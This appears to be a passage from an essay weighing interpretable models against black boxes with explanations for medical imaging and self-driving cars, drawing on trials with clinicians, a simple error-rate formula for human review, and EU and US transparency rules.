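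For a bird classifier, these requirements might include reporting how often its answer changes when someone hides the feature named in its explanation. If the explanation names a blue crown but the answer stays the same with the crown hidden, the developers would have to find out whether the classifier had other good evidence, such as the bill, or had never used the crown.

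## How much transparency does a given use need?

An app that identifies birds hardly needs checks like these, because a wrong answer does its user almost no harm. Software that reads X-rays or detects pedestrians needs stricter checks, but people disagree about what kind. Some want a model they can understand, some want proof that the model works, and others think the answer depends on who needs the information and what for.

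### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. One reason is that judges and doctors often know something that isn't in the data, and unless they can read the model, they can't tell whether it already accounts for that fact or how far to adjust its score. Another is that a post-hoc explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is misleading in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin also blames the market for the use of opaque models, because companies can profit from them without bearing the consequences of individual errors.

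Rudin's example from medical imaging is a network that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of X-ray machine. The word describes the equipment rather than the patient, so the network could be much less accurate at a hospital with different machines. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, but that even a post-hoc explanation would have done so. The example therefore supports inspecting models more than making them interpretable by design.

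Rudin proposes two possible laws. Under the stricter one, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Under the weaker one, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are. She accepts that the stricter law could discourage companies from useful work if it applied too broadly.

The strict law would be hard to apply to images. A regulator would first have to decide whether a model counts as interpretable. Many concept bottlenecks would nominally qualify, even if much of their accuracy came from leakage. The law also wouldn't apply when the interpretable model is slightly less accurate. If it makes errors on 10% of images and the black box on 8%, a hospital could use the black box without justifying the choice.

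The weaker law would at least make the accuracy gap public. But a company would make its own product look better by tuning the readable model carelessly, and the widely varying results for Label-free CBM show how much the set-up can matter. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to keep companies careful. The threat of criticism would work best if outsiders could repeat the comparison, which requires access to the data.

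### Proof that the model works

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, evidence that something works can matter more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories can also mislead doctors, as with the heart drugs mentioned earlier. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because they believed this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed the theory was wrong.

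London would restrict each system to tasks researchers have validated it for, compare it with ordinary care in trials, and keep auditing it after release. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients offset the lost accuracy.

London also interprets the pneumonia case differently. The models that rated asthma patients as low-risk were right about who would die under the hospital's usual treatment, which included intensive care for asthma. They were wrong only about who would die without that care, which the data couldn't show. He takes the case to show that people need to understand what a dataset can support, not that they need a readable model. But the mismatch was found only because the rules were readable, and further tests on the same hospital's records would probably have missed it.

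Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply to London that a model's accuracy isn't the same as its benefit to patients. Doctors have to interpret the output and decide what to do. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they find the algorithm opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand and follow could therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore.

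This is a serious objection to choosing a model by its accuracy alone. It has less force against London's full proposal, because a trial that measures what happens to patients would include the effect of doctors ignoring the advice. Hatherley and colleagues argue that it will often be uncertain in advance which model helps patients more, not that the readable model always does. That uncertainty is a reason to run the trial.

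### Different people need different information

Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Carlos Zednik, who suggests there are many black box problems, "one for every stakeholder". An explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to a doctor, and a doctor may learn nothing new from one written for a patient. On this view, we should start with what someone needs to do and ask what information would let them do it.

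| Purpose | Who needs the information | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Developers and auditors | Access to the data and the network, and experiments on altered images |
| Overseeing a system in use | A radiologist checking its output | The location of each finding, a reliable confidence score and a list of known weaknesses |
| Contesting a decision | A patient | The main findings, and how they led to the decision |
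| Investigating an accident | Safety investigators | Records of what the system detected and when |

Only some of these purposes benefit from a readable model. A patient who disputes a diagnosis needs to know which findings led to it, so a concept bottleneck could help if its scores are accurate. A marked location may be enough for a radiologist deciding whether to recheck part of an X-ray.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to list the purposes in advance, and a company could choose the ones its product already serves. Finding faults is also an open-ended purpose. Before the Pittsburgh team read its rules, nobody knew to test for asthma. Developers who want to find faults they don't yet suspect have a good reason to build a readable model, but they needn't deploy it. They could use it to find and correct errors in the data before training a more accurate network. The network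 might still have faults that the readable model doesn't share.

### When readability makes up for lower accuracy

A readable model can be less accurate than a black box and still lead to fewer mistakes, if the person using it catches more of its errors. Suppose a model is wrong in a fraction e of cases. A reviewer corrects a fraction r of these errors, but also wrongly overturns a fraction w of the model's correct outputs. The error rate of the model and reviewer together is

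E = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)w.

In an invented example, two hospitals each process 10,000 images. The first uses a readable model that makes 1,000 errors (e = 10%), and its reviewers correct 300 of them (r = 30%). The second uses a black box that makes 800 errors (e = 8%), and its reviewers correct 80 (r = 10%). If nobody overturns a correct output, 700 errors remain at the first hospital and 720 at the second. The readable model therefore results in a lower error rate after review, 7.0% compared with 7.2%.

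Now suppose that being able to read the model also leads reviewers to second-guess it and overturn 0.5% of its correct outputs. This adds 45 errors and brings the error rate to 7.45%, which is higher than the black box's. The black box has the lower error rate whenever w exceeds about 0.22%, or one correct output in 450. Because there are nine correct outputs for every error, raising w by one percentage point adds as many errors as raising r by nine points removes.

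The formula also shows how much reviewers have to contribute to make up for an accuracy gap. If nobody overturns correct outputs, a readable model with error rate e₁ matches a black box with error rate e₂ when

r₁ = 1 − (e₂/e₁)(1 − r₂).

For skin lesions, the readable M-CBM was wrong 27.3% of the time with five contributing concepts, compared with 20.6% for the unconstrained network. If doctors corrected 10% of the network's errors, they would have to correct 32% of M-CBM's to do equally well. On ImageNet100, the best concept model had an error rate of 3.86%, compared with 3.44% for the unconstrained network. Even with this gap of 0.4 points, reviewers would have to correct 20% of the concept model's errors to match the network with 10% of its errors corrected.

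The formula weights all errors equally, although a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm. It also treats r and w as known, but only experiments with real users can measure them.

### Trials with professionals

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) reported two such experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. In one, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. In the other, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heat map of the image areas that influenced the score. The table applies the formula to the results.

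| Task | Support | AI's own error rate (%) | AI errors corrected (%) | Correct outputs overturned (%) | Combined error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Score only | 2.5 | 86.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Circuit boards | Score and heat map | 2.5 | 96.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Score only | 10.0 | 57.7 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Score and heat map | 10.0 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 21.0 |

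The heat maps helped in both experiments, mainly because people overturned fewer correct outputs, but the radiologists with heat maps corrected a smaller share of the AI's errors. The heat maps seem to have worked mostly by making people more willing to accept good advice, although designers often justify explanations as a way to catch a model's mistakes.

The radiologists made at least twice as many errors as the AI would have made alone, but most of their errors were false alarms. They missed about 10% of the X-rays with lesions, while the AI missed 29%. The radiologists with heat maps did better than the AI alone if missing a lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, and many doctors would accept that it is.

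Senoner and colleagues never told participants how accurate the AI was. A radiologist who knew it was right about 90% of X-rays might have overturned fewer correct outputs even without a heat map, so the experiments can't show whether an explanation works better than a plain statement of reliability. The heat maps were also post-hoc explanations of an ordinary network, so the results don't directly support using models that are readable by design.

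*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a model closer to a concept bottleneck. The model names established signs of melanoma and marks where they appear. Its balanced accuracy, which weights melanomas and harmless moles equally, was 86.5%, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On images from another clinic, the two models were about equally accurate. However, the model has separate outputs for the signs and the diagnosis, so the signs it displays needn't be the reason for its diagnosis.

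The researchers asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, first with only the model's diagnoses and later with explanations as well. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, an improvement of less than half an image per person, and 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations. Everyone saw the same images both times, with the explanations always second, so some of the gain could come from seeing the images twice. Among the 25 dermatologists who took part under more controlled conditions, the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

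Other trials give mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the last increase wasn't significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of whether explanations improve doctors' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two.

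Doctors may also correct far fewer errors than a hospital expects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers gave the right rating only 19.8% of the time, and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time. The suggestions were wrong unusually often, in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary practice. Still, the experiment shows that experts can miss errors even when they check every output.

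None of these trials compared a readable model with a more accurate black box, the choice in the invented example. Most developers don't collect the evidence needed to make that choice. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for bedside imaging. Fifteen didn't mention explainability, and none tested whether explanations changed clinical decisions.

### Cars and other systems that act without review

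The radiologists in Senoner's experiment took about ten seconds per image. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers almost 280 metres in that time, so nobody can review everything its cameras detect. In a fully automated car, r and w are both close to zero, and the combined error rate is the model's own. With the invented error rates, the black box would make fewer errors, 8% compared with 10%.

A readable model can do little to prevent errors while a car is driving, but it can help engineers before release and investigators after a crash. Many driving systems have one readable stage, because the perception software passes a list of objects, with their positions and speeds, to a separate planning program. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators established that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.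 It kept changing its classification of her, for example from "vehicle" to "bicycle", and each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path.

Engineers can fix a fault like this once they know about it, and finding it didn't require anyone to understand how the network had turned pixels into "bicycle". A network that goes straight from camera images to steering doesn't provide such a list unless its designers add one.

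A list of objects can record an error without explaining it. Patil and Heinrichs, in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, describe a network that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign because someone had added a few small black and white rectangles. Engineers also can't rely on road tests alone to find rare errors. The United States has roughly one road death for every 100 million miles of driving. A new system would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before its makers could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe, and they might have to start again after a major software update.

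In Kim and colleagues' study, people were least willing to give up explanations in self-driving cars. They may want explanations so that someone can find out what went wrong, since passengers would rarely have time to use them to correct errors.

Similar reasoning applies to medical software that acts alone. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against unexplained medical AI in general. An explanation can't reduce immediate errors when no doctor reviews the output, so the case against autonomous black boxes has to rest on other needs, such as a patient's ability to contest a diagnosis.

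### What testing, uncertainty estimates and monitoring can do instead

Testing can provide some of the benefits of readability, even if the model isn't readable. Testing a model on local patients, as Korot and colleagues did at Moorfields, shows how often it is wrong for them. But a test only covers the conditions its designers think to include.

An uncertainty estimate can direct reviewers to the cases most likely to contain errors. Suppose the black box in the invented example flags its 2,000 least certain images, which contain 500 of its 800 errors. If reviewers check only those images and correct 40% of the 500 errors without adding any, 600 errors remain. The combined error rate is 6%, lower than the readable model's 7%, even though the reviewers saw no explanations.

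This works only if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. Developers can check this on test images, for example by seeing whether the model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, but the results may not hold for unfamiliar images. A network that relied on the word "portable" might be confidently wrong at a hospital whose machines print something else.

Patil and Heinrichs suggest having a model predict some facts the user already knows. A network that looks for Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan could also predict the patient's age and sex. They argue that a doctor has more reason to trust the diagnosis if the network gets these right, and that several fairly independent predictions are unlikely to all be wrong.

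However, if the errors are independent, the check is useless. Suppose the network misdiagnoses 10% of patients and its mistakes about patients' sex are unrelated to its misdiagnoses. Then a correct answer about sex leaves the chance of a misdiagnosis at 10%. If instead the network gets the sex wrong for half of the patients it misdiagnoses but only 5% of the others, a correct answer lowers the chance to 5.5% and a wrong one raises it to 53%. Developers would have to find extra predictions that fail when the main one does. Patil and Heinrichs accept that choosing them is difficult, and that training a network on unrelated tasks could make it less accurate.

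Monitoring after release can reveal gradual changes, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients. It takes time because someone has to establish the right answers. If a model's error rate rose from 8% to 10%, a hospital would need about 1,500 cases with confirmed diagnoses for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Monitoring also gives an individual patient no grounds for challenging a result.

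### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Rudin points out that this regulation and related plans call for at most an explanation, not an interpretable model. She adds that it isn't clear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must provide instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand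 its limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override or stop it.

If a decision seriously affects someone, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives them a right to an explanation of the decision's main elements and of the role a high-risk AI system played in it. This right covers only a list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, so it doesn't apply to most software for reading X-rays. Cars come under separate EU rules on vehicle approval, and the Act's high-risk duties mostly don't apply to them directly.

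The duties in Articles 13 and 14 aren't yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In 2024, medical-device regulators in the United States, Canada and the UK published non-binding joint guidance on transparency, asking manufacturers to explain a device's purpose, development and performance, and its logic when that information is available. Their 2021 guidance, also non-binding, recommends testing how well the person and the device perform together, and monitoring devices in use. *Beware explanations from AI* (2021) notes that a substantial share of the AI devices cleared or approved in the United States were black boxes, and cautions against requiring explanations for them because the explanations would have to be post-hoc.

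None of these laws or guidelines requires a readable internal representation. A manufacturer could try to meet Article 13 with a black box, a thorough manual and a well-tested confidence score. A concept bottleneck might make it easier to state the main elements of a decision, as Article 86 requires, if its scores didn't leak information. The Act doesn't define "sufficiently", so standards bodies, regulators and eventually courts will have to decide how much a hospital needs to know about the software it uses.
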